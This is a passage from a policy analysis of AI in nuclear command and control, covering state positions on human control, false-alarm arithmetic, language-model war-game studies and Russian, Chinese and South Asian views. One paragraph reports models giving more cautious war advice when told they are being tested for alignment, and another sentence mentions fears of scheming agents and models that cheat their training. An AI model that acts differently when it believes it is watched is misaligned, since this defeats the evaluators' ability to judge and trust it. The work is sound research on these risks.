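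| US, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | The decision and steps before and after it |
| Pakistan, comment to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions, with a condition on the quality of control |

The differences would matter if, for example, software classified a radar signal as an attack and sent the result straight to a president, who then ordered retaliation. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi formula because a human made the decision, but it would arguably break the 2022 promise because no human took part in judging the signal.

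According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), P5 experts discussed a joint promise at an online meeting in June 2024 and noted that the five governments had been unable to agree even on a general declaration of human responsibility. They still thought a joint declaration "ought to be achievable", since the five had already made such statements individually or as the three Western powers. This somewhat overstated the record at the time. China had not yet made its statement with Biden, and as late as February 2025 Saltini knew of no similar Russian statement, only a consensus among Russian experts (*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, 2025). Russia's report to the 2026 review conference largely provides such a statement, so the experts' argument is stronger now.

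International texts have not all moved in the same direction, though. The outcome document of the next REAIM summit, REAIM (2026), cites the Seoul blueprint but omits the nuclear clause, and says more generally that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. The 2026 treaty review ended without an agreed outcome. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but that all nine of those states boycotted the conference.

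### Where the P5 agree and where they differ

The European Leadership Network's project provides the best evidence from the dialogues of how far the agreement extends. It involved more direct discussion between rivals than its public event in 2024 suggested. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes two workshops. At the first, specialists presented surveys the network had commissioned of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature. The second brought together experts from all five states, including defence practitioners and people from companies, for two tabletop exercises. Participants had to handle a crisis believing that their adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.

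Saltini found that specialists in all five countries saw uses for AI in surveillance, early warning, decision support and communications. They shared fears that operators would trust faulty or poisoned data and that a rival would adopt the technology first. She also inferred from open sources that all five countries regard complete automation of nuclear decisions as unacceptable, but their governments still have a motive to automate much of what comes before the decision.

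The five nuclear-weapon states differ on what a "human in the loop" has to do. Saltini judged the United States the clearest about human responsibility for the final decision, with Britain and France close behind. Chinese official texts supported human control of weapons without saying what AI might do in nuclear systems, although scholars and some military officers expected it to remain in a supporting role. Russia's position was even less clear. In Saltini's table of possible AI uses, every Russian entry comes from experts rather than official sources. One of those uses is "semi-automatic launch order transmission", which shows how much could be automated even if a human gives the order.

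States with different nuclear doctrines may also want different things from AI. A state that promises never to use nuclear weapons first, as China does, would probably want AI to detect an attack and keep its forces able to retaliate. A state that might use them first could also want quick advice during a conventional war. Russia treats an attack on its nuclear command as possible grounds for nuclear use, so it has a particular interest in systems that still work after being attacked. Britain relies on submarines and would value secure links to them. These are mostly Saltini's inferences from doctrine, not plans the governments have disclosed, but they are plausible, and they suggest that a single rule about "AI in nuclear command" would require each state to give up something different.

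The study also reports differences between countries in openness, in how closely armed forces work with private companies, and in how much officials say about ethics. The three Western states have published more on ethical use than Russia or China. These differences make a promise of human control harder to check, but governments can still make one. Saltini recommends that officials discuss keeping human control while participants in unofficial dialogues work out what oversight means in practice. This division is sensible because officials can commit a government to a principle, while engineers in an unofficial dialogue are more likely to know whether a particular interface makes that principle impossible to apply.

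### In the loop, on the loop and in control

The phrase "in the loop" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 American definition, a system has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human on the loop will still fire, but one with a human in the loop will not.

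Neither phrase describes how well the person understands the situation. The term "meaningful human control" is meant to cover this. Pugwash holds that decision-makers have such control only if they understand the systems they use, can challenge the outputs, can consult independent assessments, and have the authority and time to reject a recommendation. A leader who lacks these and approves what a machine has selected and framed may have only "nominal" control.

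The main objection to putting the launch decision first comes from participants in the dialogues, often ones who support the principle. The P5 experts who met online in June 2024 pointed out that aides briefing a leader could be using AI to compile their information. The leader might never see the software and might believe that no AI was involved. Lin (2025), a Stanford specialist, raised the same problem in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for Pugwash, asking what would happen if the president were "being informed only by screens driven by GPT".

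Lin argues that even the broad American promise, which covers actions "informing" a decision, does not ensure an appropriate level of human judgment, because a human can be present at every step and still add nothing. He prefers to examine each function separately, asking whether mistakes would do little harm, whether a person has time to review the output, whether anyone could check it against facts, and whether operators could switch off the AI and keep the rest of the system running. In his rough scoring, day-to-day management of the forces passes all these tests and the decision on nuclear use fails all of them. He places monitoring for an attack in between, because he thinks people usually have time to review the output but the stakes are high.

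Saltini's risk scale supports a similar conclusion. She rates the impact of autonomous retaliation as "very high", but she rates identifying launch preparations and suggesting actions in a crisis only one step lower. A promise to keep humans in control of the final decision covers only the highest-rated risk.

In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia supported human control over weapons that use AI but opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear definition in international law. Russia has a point, since diplomats could argue for years about what is meaningful. But "human control" and Russia's own phrase, "decisive role," have no agreed definition either, and vague terms suit a government that wants to avoid specific commitments. Pugwash's conditions would be more useful in a negotiation than the word "meaningful," because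 officials can at least discuss whether a leader has an independent assessment or enough time.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy reports that the P5 experts who met in December 2024 moved somewhat in this direction. They welcomed the Seoul blueprint and the Biden–Xi statement, but said more work was needed to define the human element so that judgment would "remain meaningful". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

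Defenders of the narrow principle reasonably answer that governments can't define good judgment before they have agreed that a human should exercise it, and that a modest promise is better than none. But the narrow promise may be the part that matters least. If no state intends to let a machine decide, the promise changes nobody's behaviour, and Saltini (2025) adds that there is no simple way to verify it. Its value depends on whether governments go on to discuss what information reaches the leader.

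### A worked false alarm

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real warning system.

Suppose a sensor makes a million checks, and 100 of them coincide with a real attack. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks with no attack. It would then detect 99 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,099 alarms would be real.

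If a second sensor, such as a radar, has the same error rates as the satellite and works independently of it, both will detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, but only about one of the satellite's 1,000 false alarms will coincide with a false alarm from the radar. When both give the alarm, the attack is therefore real about 98 times in 99, or 99% of the time. When only the satellite gives the alarm, the chance of a real attack drops to about 0.1%.

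A second program that reads the same satellite data and makes the same errors adds no information. It repeats every false alarm, so the chance of a real attack is still 9% even though the leader now sees two warnings. Even a partial overlap in errors makes a second warning much less informative. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm on the radar, two alarms mean a real attack only about 49% of the time.

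This is a good reason for the Geneva experts' advice that, where rules-based AI supports decisions, leaders should have "other sources of input for comparative assessment". Participants in the European Leadership Network's exercises similarly wanted early-warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data sources. Satellite and radar do not provide independent checks if one program interprets both and gives the leader a single assessment, because a flaw in the program can corrupt both readings.

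In Lin's "test tape" problem, an extreme case, a recording of a simulated attack gets into a live warning system, and every screen fed by that system may show the same false attack. He argues that AI can't fix this, because only knowledge from outside the command system could reveal that the attack was a test.

The 9% result depends on the assumption that an attack was very unlikely before the alarm. If a crisis had already raised the chance to one in 100, the same single alarm would be right about 91% of the time. Somebody has to judge that initial chance, and a human can do so from politics and intelligence. A program has no past nuclear wars between major powers from which to learn the figure. Human judgment can still fail, because a leader who wrongly thinks war is imminent will also read too much into the alarm.

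If a president launches after the first alarm in the original example, when there is a 91% chance that no attack is under way, the narrow promise is still kept, because a human was in the loop and made the decision freely.

### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Supporters of AI in nuclear command say it would give leaders more time to think. According to Saltini, American and Soviet planners automated parts of early warning during the Cold War for the same reason, so that officials would have longer to consider retaliation, but then found that false alarms made it essential for humans to check the warnings. The United States now has the same interest in giving its leaders more time to decide. In their 2022 paper, the three Western powers also promised procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action".

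Many of the P5 experts who met in June 2024 expected the opposite and identified faster decision-making as the major problem with AI in nuclear systems. Daryl Kimball made a related argument to the Nobel laureates' assembly in July 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warns that speed may endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. He quotes the head of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to how the command interprets data.

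Both sides can be right, because they are describing different moments in a crisis. After a launch, distance and trajectory fix the missiles' flight time, and the attacker's software can't shorten it. If a leader has eight minutes and AI cuts the assessment from three minutes to one, the leader gains two minutes, regardless of what the attacker has bought. Even this gain is uncertain. Pugwash's participants warned that staff could lose any time saved to verifying the outputs, and Lin expects AI to bring only marginal benefits to the assessment of an attack because physics limits the process.

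The faster one state can find another's missiles, the less time the other has to decide whether to launch them. Suppose State B needs three hours to find State A's mobile missiles, and AI reduces this to 20 minutes. State A's leaders now have 20 minutes to move the missiles, trust that some will survive, or launch them. If State A buys the same software, it may recognise the danger sooner, but it will not regain the lost time, and State B's leaders will face the same pressure. The June 2024 summary includes a version of this fear, that a state might use its weapons earlier in a crisis if it thinks its rival can find them all.

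Faster analysis probably helps a leader who must judge whether missiles are already coming, provided the output is reliable, but it takes time away from a leader who is trying to judge whether an attack might come soon. When both sides speed up, the pressure before a launch looks like the greater danger, because leaders still have the most to gain from waiting at that point. A promise about who gives the final order does not address that pressure. Lin would rather give leaders more time by limiting the weapons that leave them so little, which might reduce the pressure to use AI at all.

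### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models provide some evidence of the advice an aide might get from one in a crisis. Studies from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they tested much older models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented countries and found that most models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China scenario without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. These results stayed in the policy debate. Saltini's 2025 brief, for example, quotes a model that justified nuclear escalation with the words "I just want to have peace in the world".

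Newer experiments have more mixed results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games. The 95% figure does not measure nuclear use, but the use of tactical nuclear weapons was also common, occurring in 64% to 86% of each model's games. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme.

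Payne's most relevant finding for the argument about time is that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which is worrying in a tool that might list options for a leader.

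*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and each model received every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. These rates are not comparable with those from long games between opponents, because single-question tests may produce more restraint and leave out options such as private messages or a request for more information.

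The inconsistency of the answers matters more for human control than the average. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asked once would see a confident recommendation and have no reason to suspect that asking again might produce a different one. But the study has no human baseline, and experts might also disagree with one another or with their own earlier answers.

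The language a model works in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game is too artificial to show how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis, since the victim can't retaliate and the prompt never mentions civilians. But the results suggest that tests in English may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in another language.

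Another weakness of safety tests is that models may answer more cautiously when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a full-scale war. The prompt did not mention nuclear weapons. Telling the models that they were being "tested for alignment with human values" cut the average score from about 21 to 7 on a 100-point scale, and every model's score fell. A defence ministry could therefore approve an AI adviser that seemed cautious in testing but was more warlike in use. To detect this, its testers would have to compare the model's answers with and without signs of a test, which a promise that a human will make the final decision does not oblige them to do.

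## The Russian and Chinese case: AI as a threat to the ability to retaliate

Russian and Chinese experts generally accept that a person should order any nuclear strike, but many worry more about whether their countries would have any weapons left to retaliate with. They fear that the United States will use AI to find and destroy most of their nuclear forces and to shoot down the few missiles that survive. A state could lose its deterrent this way even if it kept a human at every step of its chain of command.

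### How better targeting could undo a deterrent

Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, makes the argument most fully in the book that Saalman edited after the Beijing workshop. China has kept its nuclear force small and relies on mobile missiles that are hard to find. The force only has to leave an attacker unsure of having destroyed all of it, a condition Li calls "first-strike uncertainty".

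Li fears that AI will remove this uncertainty. Software that recognises objects in satellite and drone images could reveal where China deploys its missiles, the routes they take and their launch sites. At sea, similar software could identify submarines by their sound, and unmanned underwater vehicles could approach them. The United States could then strike these targets, perhaps without nuclear weapons. (Chinese writers often mention Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons.) Missile defences with better target recognition could intercept any missiles China still managed to launch. To keep its deterrent credible, China would have to put its weapons on higher alert, and in a crisis both sides would be inclined to strike first.

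A state in this position could also disperse its launchers, automate part of its response or adopt launch on warning. Dispersal is probably the safest choice, though it gives commanders more scattered units to control. Automation and launch on warning both make a false alarm more dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows why a small arsenal is so sensitive to better targeting. Suppose State A has 100 mobile missiles, and State B can destroy 90% of them before launch and intercept 80% of the rest. On average two missiles land, and there is about a 13% chance that none does. If AI raises the two figures to 97% and 90%, the average falls to 0.3 and the chance that none lands rises to about 74%. These modest improvements have a large combined effect because they multiply. If State A had 1,000 missiles, three would still land on average at the improved rates, and the chance that none lands would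 be about 5%. The calculation treats each missile's fate as independent. In a real attack, one mistaken assumption about decoys might save dozens of missiles at once, and State B could not be sure of discovering the mistake beforehand.

Li's most concrete evidence is a 2017 University of Missouri study. Researchers trained a model on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites, and it found such sites in China with about 90% accuracy in 42 minutes, a job that would take a human nearly 60 hours. The study shows that software can search quickly, but air-defence sites tend to stay in place and have a recognisable layout. A truck-mounted missile may move before the next satellite passes, and Li notes that the method had trouble with camouflage.

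He also points out that the hunted side could use AI to plan missile routes around satellite passes, make submarines quieter and build better decoys. Better identification might prevent a war, because a navy hunting conventional submarines would be less likely to sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles by mistake.

### What the experts said in Beijing

Chinese participants raised the same fear with Americans at the Beijing workshop in September 2018. According to Saalman, one Chinese expert said China had not changed its policy of no first use. But the expert added that if American advances turned China's second strike into a "third strike", so that China suffered successive attacks and lost its chance to retaliate, China would have to take countermeasures in advance.

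Saalman doesn't say which countermeasures the expert had in mind. China could hide its launchers or build more of them without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is harder to reconcile with that promise. China could argue that an enemy who has already fired nuclear missiles has used them first, but the successive attacks might begin with conventional weapons, and a nuclear launch in reply to those would be first use.

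Chinese experts were also pessimistic about submarines, the usual alternative to vulnerable land-based missiles. They argued that China's submarines were already at risk because their propulsion is relatively noisy and the South China Sea is shallow, and that unmanned vessels would increase the risk. If the experts are right, China cannot simply move its deterrent to sea when its land-based missiles become easier to find.

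Russian and American participants both thought that automation bias, the habit of relying too much on an automated system, could add to time pressure and lead to rash decisions. Both groups also said that faster processing could give people longer to check information. Saalman doesn't say how many participants shared these views.

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, names Nikolay Markotkin, Vasily Kashin and Vadim Kozyulin as its representatives in Beijing. RIAC also lists France and Britain among the countries present, which SIPRI's notice does not. RIAC's longer account of the workshop reports a consensus that nuclear powers would soon use machine learning to modernise their strategic weapons. It warns of an "acceleration race", in which one side's faster decisions lead its rival to look for faster delivery systems. Weaker nuclear powers might then be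 tempted to automate retaliation.

RIAC cites the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, and the American Operation Looking Glass as precedents. Looking Glass is a poor comparison because it was an airborne command post with officers aboard, not an automatic launcher. The participants proposed, among other things, separating early-warning systems from launch-decision systems, which would address the danger more directly than a general promise of human control.

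### Russian writing on AI and nuclear forces

Russian experts do not share one definition of AI. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes two expert communities that overlap only occasionally. Authors in military journals write about early warning, command and the technical management of nuclear forces, while authors in international relations journals write about strategic stability and arms control. The lack of shared terminology complicates discussion even inside Russia.

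The Russian essays in Saalman's volume use the term "AI" in widely varying ways. Kashin, a Moscow specialist on China's defence industry, discusses AI alongside robots, electronic warfare and unmanned vehicles in general. Kozyulin, of the PIR Center in Moscow, focuses more on how much people delegate to software. Under "command by directive", an operator tells the software what to do at every waypoint; under "command by plan", the software chooses how to reach the waypoints; and under "command by intent", it receives only the objective, such as securing an area. A Russian who says that nuclear forces already use AI may therefore mean automation that an American engineer would not call AI.

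Russia inherited a long history of such automation from the Soviet Union. The best-known example is Perimeter, which Li describes as a system that would launch missiles automatically if its seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors detected a nuclear attack. In other accounts, officers in a bunker take the last step. Petr Topychkanov wrote about autonomy in Russian nuclear forces for SIPRI's first volume, and Dmitry Stefanovich wrote about Russian strategic weapons for the South Asian one.

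Such a system could make a leader more patient, because a president who believes that retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But the system becomes dangerous if its sensors mistake something else for an attack, and a weaker state that copied the idea with less reliable sensors would run a greater risk.

A shortage of money also pushes Russia towards automation. Kashin calculates that its economy in 2018 was 15.7% of the size of China's and 19.4% of America's, adjusted for prices, so it has to concentrate on a few technologies that might bring a breakthrough. By 2019 the Strategic Rocket Force was using Nerekhta, a small robotic vehicle that guards nuclear assets against saboteurs. Kashin acknowledges that the Uran-9, an unmanned light tank, had trouble working with other troops because its operator could not see enough of its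 surroundings.

Kozyulin worries more about what he calls "strategic time pressure" than about any one machine. As commanders hand the collection and analysis of data to software, they have less time to evaluate its conclusions. He compares this to the stock exchange, where people set priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. Officers at a future command board might only choose among scenarios that AI had compiled and press start. This is a Russian version of the problem of nominal control that Lin and Pugwash raise, and Kozyulin described it before language models could draft the scenarios.

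He also wants to discuss AI as part of strategic stability rather than as a separate technology. He warns that AI could help a state achieve military dominance, or even a disarming first strike, through missile defence, cyberattacks, electronic jamming, hypersonic missiles and space weapons. Russia and China took a similar line in a 2016 joint statement, which said that a purely military view of strategic stability, centred on nuclear weapons, was too narrow. This approach has an obvious attraction for Moscow, because a negotiation about AI would also become a negotiation about American missile defence. But a deal that broad would be much harder to conclude than an agreement on a single use of AI.

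### Poseidon

Foreign participants in Beijing also had a Russian weapon to worry about. President Putin had announced in March 2018 that Russia was developing a fast, deep-diving unmanned submersible with intercontinental range. That July, the defence ministry announced tests of the submersible, which it called Poseidon. It has a nuclear engine, and RIAC cites media reports of a two-megaton warhead. Kashin says one of its missions is to strengthen Russia's second-strike capability.

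Poseidon makes sense as an answer to missile defence, because interceptors built to hit warheads in space or the atmosphere cannot stop an underwater vehicle. It would also be a poor weapon for a disarming attack, because even at 100 kilometres an hour it would need more than four days to cover 10,000 kilometres, and by then its target's missiles could have moved or fired. Poseidon could therefore be stabilising under Podvig's definition of strategic stability, since it might reassure Russia that it could retaliate.

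Some participants objected that nobody could contact Poseidon to stop it after a mistaken launch. RIAC replies that this is an old problem, because submerged nuclear submarines could not receive an order to abort a launch either. The comparison leaves out the submarine's crew, who can question an order before they fire, and the length of Poseidon's journey. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it lands within about half an hour. After a mistaken Poseidon launch, both governments could know about the error for days and be unable to do anything.

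Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, two South Korean nuclear engineers, objected to Poseidon on environmental grounds. An ordinary nuclear missile sheds its stages before its warhead explodes, but Poseidon would destroy its own reactor along with the target, which they expected to cause much greater and longer-lasting contamination. They wanted countries to put nuclear-powered autonomous weapons on the agenda for the 2020 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That conference was delayed until 2022 and ended without an agreed document. In October 2025, Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon with its reactor running.

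### China: a broader stability and the fear of missing an attack

In Saalman's volume, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the Cold War balance between two superpowers has become "complex strategic stability", which includes conventional forces, cyberspace, space, economic ties and many more countries. She divides the influences on it into technical factors (weapons and forces), behavioural factors (what states do with them) and institutional factors (the rules and habits that build up between states).

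Cai says AI can affect this balance in five ways. It can change nuclear forces, strengthen conventional forces, alter a country's wider economic and strategic power, encourage risky behaviour, and make states anxious about falling behind. She thinks some of these effects could be beneficial. Better early warning might prevent a mistaken launch, and greater transparency might build trust. But she thinks AI that finds mobile missiles would hurt China and Russia most, because they rely mainly on such missiles for deterrence.

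The strength of her theory is explaining why a Chinese planner might see an American drone or satellite as a nuclear problem. It is less helpful to a negotiator because her tables include AI's effects on public services and the quality of life, and almost any policy could count as a threat to a balance defined that broadly. Her fifth category is the most useful in practice, because a state can begin an arms race out of anxiety without proof that its rival's software works.

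Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books on AI and autonomy. She argues that American analysts worry mostly about false alarms, while Chinese analysts worry more about false negatives, above all a stealthy and precise strike that their systems fail to detect. She finds a similar concern in Russia. She adds that better Chinese surveillance could be stabilising if it made Beijing less afraid of a surprise attack.

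She also reports that these technical writings contain little or nothing about keeping a human in the loop. This is concerning but does not prove that China intends to automate a launch, since engineers writing about flight control may leave command policy to others. Li, himself an engineer, insists in the same volume that people must keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons.

### Chinese views in 2026

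Jiang Tianjiao, another Fudan scholar, became more alarmed over seven years. In his essay for Saalman's book, he warned that AI combined with drones and remote sensing could expose nuclear forces, but thought that people had probably exaggerated AI's revolutionary role. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, calls a nuclear crisis triggered by AI potentially "extremely pressing and catastrophic".

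Jiang's worries have also moved from single technologies to combinations. He thinks the United States could fit interceptors, lasers or jammers to satellites like those in Starlink, SpaceX's commercial internet network, as part of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. Cyberattacks on satellites or ground stations could then reach nuclear command. He connects this with the American idea of "left of launch" operations, which would disable an enemy's missiles electronically before they fly. Much of this describes what the United States could do, and Jiang offers little evidence that it plans to use Starlink this way. He also mistakes the 95% figure from Payne's war games for the rate of nuclear use.

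Jiang's recommendations are more specific than his threat assessment. He recommends that China and the United States explore a promise not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command or poison their data, and a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. The ban would start in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then expand through talks with other countries, and perhaps become a treaty. It could affect Russia's Poseidon only at a later stage, because Russia would not be a party to the first.

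He also reports that some Chinese experts recommend a policy of no first use as a remedy. A state that never plans to fire first needs a simpler command system and can wait longer before deciding. But Jiang says this benefit depends on a reliable second-strike capability, which Li and the "third strike" expert fear China may lose and which a no-first-use policy can't provide.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) surveys a wider range of Chinese writing and finds less alarm overall. Chinese analysts expect American surveillance to threaten land- and sea-based launchers, and AI to improve missile defence. Yet Yuan finds general confidence that strategic stability can survive. AI applications are still tentative, and nuclear-armed states protect their forces by hardening them, hiding them and building in spares. Yuan reports that these analysts have little trust in AI and emphasise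 human intervention in nuclear command.

Jiang and Yuan do not necessarily disagree, because an expert can believe that deterrence will hold and still want to stop a rival from testing it. But Yuan's survey is a good reason not to treat the "third strike" remark as the general Chinese view. Yuan also reports the judgment that nuclear-armed states have shown no clear intention of applying AI or autonomy to their nuclear weapons. This looks odd, because Poseidon is an autonomous nuclear weapon by Kashin's description.

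### What Japanese and South Korean experts added

A dialogue limited to Russians, Chinese and Americans would have missed much of the discussion of smaller states. One East Asian participant in Beijing said that every state in the region was in effect a nuclear power, with or without nuclear weapons, because each affected the nuclear balance. Su Fei describes, for example, a planned South Korean army drone unit, Dronebot Jeontudan, whose main task would be to watch North Korea's nuclear and missile sites, and which might attack in swarms during a war. A country without nuclear weapons could therefore threaten a nuclear-armed neighbour's ability to retaliate, and North Korea might respond to Seoul much as China responds to Washington.

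Saalman found a "prevailing view" in the essays that AI was the ultimate equaliser, which a weaker state could use to strengthen its forces. Cheap drones could wear down expensive defences, and cyberattacks could reach a distant enemy. Cai adds that countries now catch up with new technology in a year or two instead of decades. But experts in the region also feared that strong states would gain most from AI and become bolder. Both effects are possible, because software is relatively cheap to copy while satellites, ocean sensors and accurate missiles are not. AI is probably more useful to a weak state for harassing a strong state than for finding the strong state's nuclear forces.

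Japan and South Korea also depend on extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Arie Koichi, a lieutenant colonel at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, thought AI in conventional and nuclear forces could weaken this protection. He wanted Tokyo and Seoul to join consultations on the technology. He also recommended more scenario exercises, because analysts had discussed weapons like Poseidon as tactical problems without working out their strategic effects.

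According to Saalman, experts from Japan, South Korea and Russia offered the most concrete ideas on arms control. Nishida Michiru, the Japanese foreign ministry's disarmament official, argued that a treaty must clearly distinguish what it controls from everything else, and that the parties must be able to verify compliance. AI meets neither requirement because the same software has civilian and military uses, so he preferred rules on behaviour to rules on technology. He placed the uses of AI along a spectrum, and defensive uses such as early warning seemed to him more promising subjects for agreement than offensive uses in nuclear forces or in attacks on a rival's nuclear command.

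Kozyulin's proposals were compatible with this. He suggested extending the Vienna Document, under which European states and their partners exchange military information, to unmanned combat aircraft, and thought East Asia might later adopt similar measures. His approach and Nishida's are more practical than Cai's broad framework because officials can begin with one weapon or one kind of conduct. However, the Japanese contributors paid too little attention to Japan itself. They concentrated on China, Russia and the United States, leaving Saalman unsure how far Japan had integrated AI into its own forces.

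### The American replies

The American participants did not dispute that AI could make weapons easier to find. They mostly questioned what could be done about it. They said that earlier arms control treaties limited development and testing, but that states are acquiring AI too quickly for that approach, and nobody can readily verify what a program does. One American added that a commander would struggle to rely on a system without knowing the principles behind its behaviour. That difficulty should discourage any state from automating its nuclear forces.

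In her own analysis, Saalman replies more sharply that American planners respond to the weapons Russia and China build, not just the doctrines they announce. Washington gives less weight to a Chinese promise of no first use if China is also developing a hypersonic glider and leaving unclear whether it will carry a nuclear warhead. Moscow and Beijing see such weapons as insurance against American missile defence and precision strike, but Americans see them as new threats that require a response. She also warns that China's efforts to make sure it detects an attack could lead to a false alarm, which would endanger both China and the United States.

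Another possible reply is that the feared first strike might never become practical, because, as Cai concedes, recognising targets automatically and combining data from many sensors remained extremely difficult. This is the strongest reason to doubt the Russian and Chinese case, but it should reassure Beijing only to a limited extent. Chinese planners have to prepare for the American forces of ten or twenty years from now, and if they wrongly assume that their missiles will stay hidden, China could lose its whole deterrent. The technical doubt is a better argument against drastic measures now, such as automatic retaliation, than against precautions.

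American officials also used to say that their homeland missile defences were meant for limited threats such as North Korea and were too small to stop a Russian or Chinese attack. President Trump's January 2025 order for the shield that became Golden Dome names peer adversaries among the threats. Its interceptors may never work well enough to matter, but Washington can no longer tell Russia and China that its defences are not meant to stop their missiles.

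### The claims of 2018 and 2019 since then

Events have supported the view that China would not leave its small force exposed. In 2019 SIPRI estimated China's arsenal at about 290 warheads, and Saalman described its growth as relatively modest. The arsenal has since more than doubled, and the Pentagon has said since 2020 that China intends to move towards launch on warning. Both developments fit Li's prediction, but they don't show that AI was the cause, because missile defence, conventional weapons and China's wider ambitions could also explain them.

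The United States and China are now each trying to track the other's submarines. Yuan cites a 2026 study according to which China has deployed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the goal of eventually tracking American submarines worldwide. He judges that China still trails the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap. American experts may therefore come to share more of China's concern about submarine tracking, which could give both countries a reason to discuss limits on it.

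Russian fears about drones have also become more credible. The European Leadership Network reported in 2023 that Russian authors worried about AI-enabled drones attacking nuclear forces or command sites. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to damage strategic bombers at their bases. The attack left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched, so it did not threaten the country's overall ability to retaliate, but it showed that a country without nuclear weapons could destroy part of a nuclear force cheaply.

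Other claims from the Beijing period are now out of date. Saalman found that Chinese technical authors ignored human control, but that is weak evidence of official policy now that Beijing has endorsed human control, both with Washington and in its November 2025 white paper. The list of feared technologies has also grown since Jiang's 2019 essay. He now includes AI agents that drift from their instructions, models that scheme and software that finds ways to cheat its own training.

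The central claim, that AI will let one state find nearly all of another's nuclear weapons at once, remains unproven. No government has publicly demonstrated this ability, and a government that had it would have good reason to keep it secret.

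## Indian and Pakistani views and what the South Asian talks added

Pakistani experts fear India much as Chinese experts fear the United States. Both worry that a richer rival with better sensors and more accurate missiles might find their country's smaller nuclear force and destroy most of it. Indian experts see the problem as both the stronger side, against Pakistan, and the weaker side, against China. The Pakistani and Indian views both appear in the book that followed SIPRI's Colombo workshop of February 2019.

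The worry predates both countries' declared arsenals. Topychkanov recalls in his introduction to the book that an Indian minister told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1988, ten years before India and Pakistan carried out their nuclear tests, that satellites, sensors and "fifth generation computers" were putting command systems in danger of becoming increasingly automated.

### What the Colombo authors concluded

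Topychkanov found that both countries were trying to catch up in military AI. India's progress was modest beside that of the United States, Russia and China, and Pakistan's was even less visible. He blamed limited funding and inefficient state research and industry. But Pakistan publishes much less than India, so he had to judge its programmes from indirect signs, and its progress may be less visible partly because it is better hidden.

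None of the eight authors endorsed the view that AI could cause a nuclear war between India and either of its rivals in the foreseeable future. Most thought bringing AI into Indian and Pakistani nuclear forces could still affect stability, and a majority wanted governments to act early. Only three of the eight came from India or Pakistan, so these majorities are weak evidence of opinion in the two countries.

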